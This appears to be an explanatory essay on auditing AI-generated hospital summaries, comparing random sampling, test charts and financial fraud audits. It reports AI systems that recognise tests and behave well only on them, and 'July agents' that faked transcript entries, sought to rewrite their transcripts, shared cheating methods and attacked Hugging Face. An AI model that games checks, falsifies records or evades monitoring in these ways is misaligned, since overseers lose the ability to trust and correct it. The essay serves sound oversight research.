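Xu and colleagues also used human evaluations to verify the auditor's reliability. Those evaluations can show whether people and the auditor read a transcript the same way, but not whether either is right about the model's intentions. By contrast, when a clinical summary records a splint that nobody applied, a clinician can prove the statement false without knowing why the model wrote it.

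A more direct test would vary only whether the model is told to expect a check. Researchers could give a model the same citation task many times and, in half of the runs, tell it that somebody will look up every reference. If false citations became rarer in those runs, they would depend on the check, regardless of what the model wrote in its reasoning. If the rate stayed the same, they would look like ordinary mistakes. The *LH-Deception* experiment can't separate these two cases because it varied the pressure on the model but not the chance of discovery.

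This test would not be conclusive either, because a warning might make a model take more care, as a clinician does with a note that a lawyer will read. Either way, the hospital's practical concern is that the summaries nobody checks would be worse than the ones it audits.

### What a sample of 300 can find

Random sampling avoids much of this difficulty, because it does not require the checker to judge intent. Suppose a hospital's system has written 10,000 summaries, of which 100 (1%) contain a serious error. The hospital draws 300 at random and clinicians compare each with its chart. If they notice every serious error, the chance that the sample contains none is about

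(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The hospital would therefore find at least one serious error about 95% of the time. Reading the charts would take nearly 1,200 hours, at almost four hours for each long emergency chart. If the clinicians noticed only half of the serious errors, the chance of finding none would rise to about 22%, the same as for perfect readers facing an error rate of 0.5%.

Sampling is a poor way to catch a rare error that does great harm. If the system makes an error in only one of 10,000 summaries, and chooses which one, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. The hospital would have to read 9,500 summaries to raise that chance to 95%. One bad summary usually puts one patient at risk, but a single action by an agent with access to a company's systems could do far more damage.

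A different problem arises if the system can recognise tests. Suppose the hospital sends it 300 test charts instead of sampling its ordinary work. The system recognises nine out of ten as tests and summarises those without error, but makes a serious error in 1% of the others. The hospital would observe a serious error rate of 0.1% on average, and the chance of finding no serious errors is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%.

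| Situation | Rate in the check | Chance that 300 checks find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of summaries have a serious error | 1% | 5% |
| The same, but clinicians notice only half | 0.5% | 22% |
| The system recognises nine checks in ten | 0.1% | 74% |
| One summary in 10,000 has an error | 0.01% | 97% |

The hospital would need about 3,000 test charts to have a 95% chance of seeing an error in the third situation. Reading them would take nearly 12,000 hours if they were as long as emergency patients' charts. Making the test charts look like ordinary ones would take less time if it worked, but the hospital would have to guess how the system recognises test charts.

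If the hospital waits until the system has written all its summaries, then randomly draws 300 for clinicians to check, the system cannot save its good behaviour for those 300. Even a system that recognised tests perfectly could not tell which summaries would be checked, because all of them are ordinary work when it writes them.

This audit only works if the text is fixed, so the hospital has to store copies of the summary and the chart that the system can't edit. Some of the July agents, for example, searched for ways to rewrite their transcripts after the event. A summarizer that only reads a chart and returns a text has no such opportunity unless the hospital gives it one. The hospital also has to make its choice of summaries to audit unpredictable, since a system could adapt to an audit that always covered the first week of the month.

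Sampling could also have detected the July attack, because so many agents took part. If OpenAI launched 50,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 1.4% of them, and a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had a more than 98% chance of including at least one attacker. OpenAI would still have needed AI help to read the sample, and by then the attack would have happened. An agent's harmful action takes effect at once, whereas a hospital can often correct a bad summary before anyone acts on it.

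### Fraud and error in financial audits

Financial auditors have long checked records kept by the people they are auditing. ISA 240 is the international standard on how they should deal with fraud. According to *ISA 240 (Revised)*, a page by the IAASB, which sets the standard, the new version applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

The accounting firm Crowe's *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit* explains that an auditor seeks reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. The risk of missing a misstatement is higher with fraud, because fraud may involve deliberate concealment or collusion. The July agents attempted both, with faked entries in their transcripts and a message board for sharing ways to cheat. A summarizer's ordinary fabrications involve neither, so a detection rate measured on them probably overstates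 how well checking would work on a system that hides its errors.

Crowe also points out that the revised standard does not turn every audit into a forensic investigation, which has a different purpose and scope. Specific allegations or suspicious signs may warrant an investigation. The alert of 27 June, nearly two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, could have been such a sign for OpenAI.
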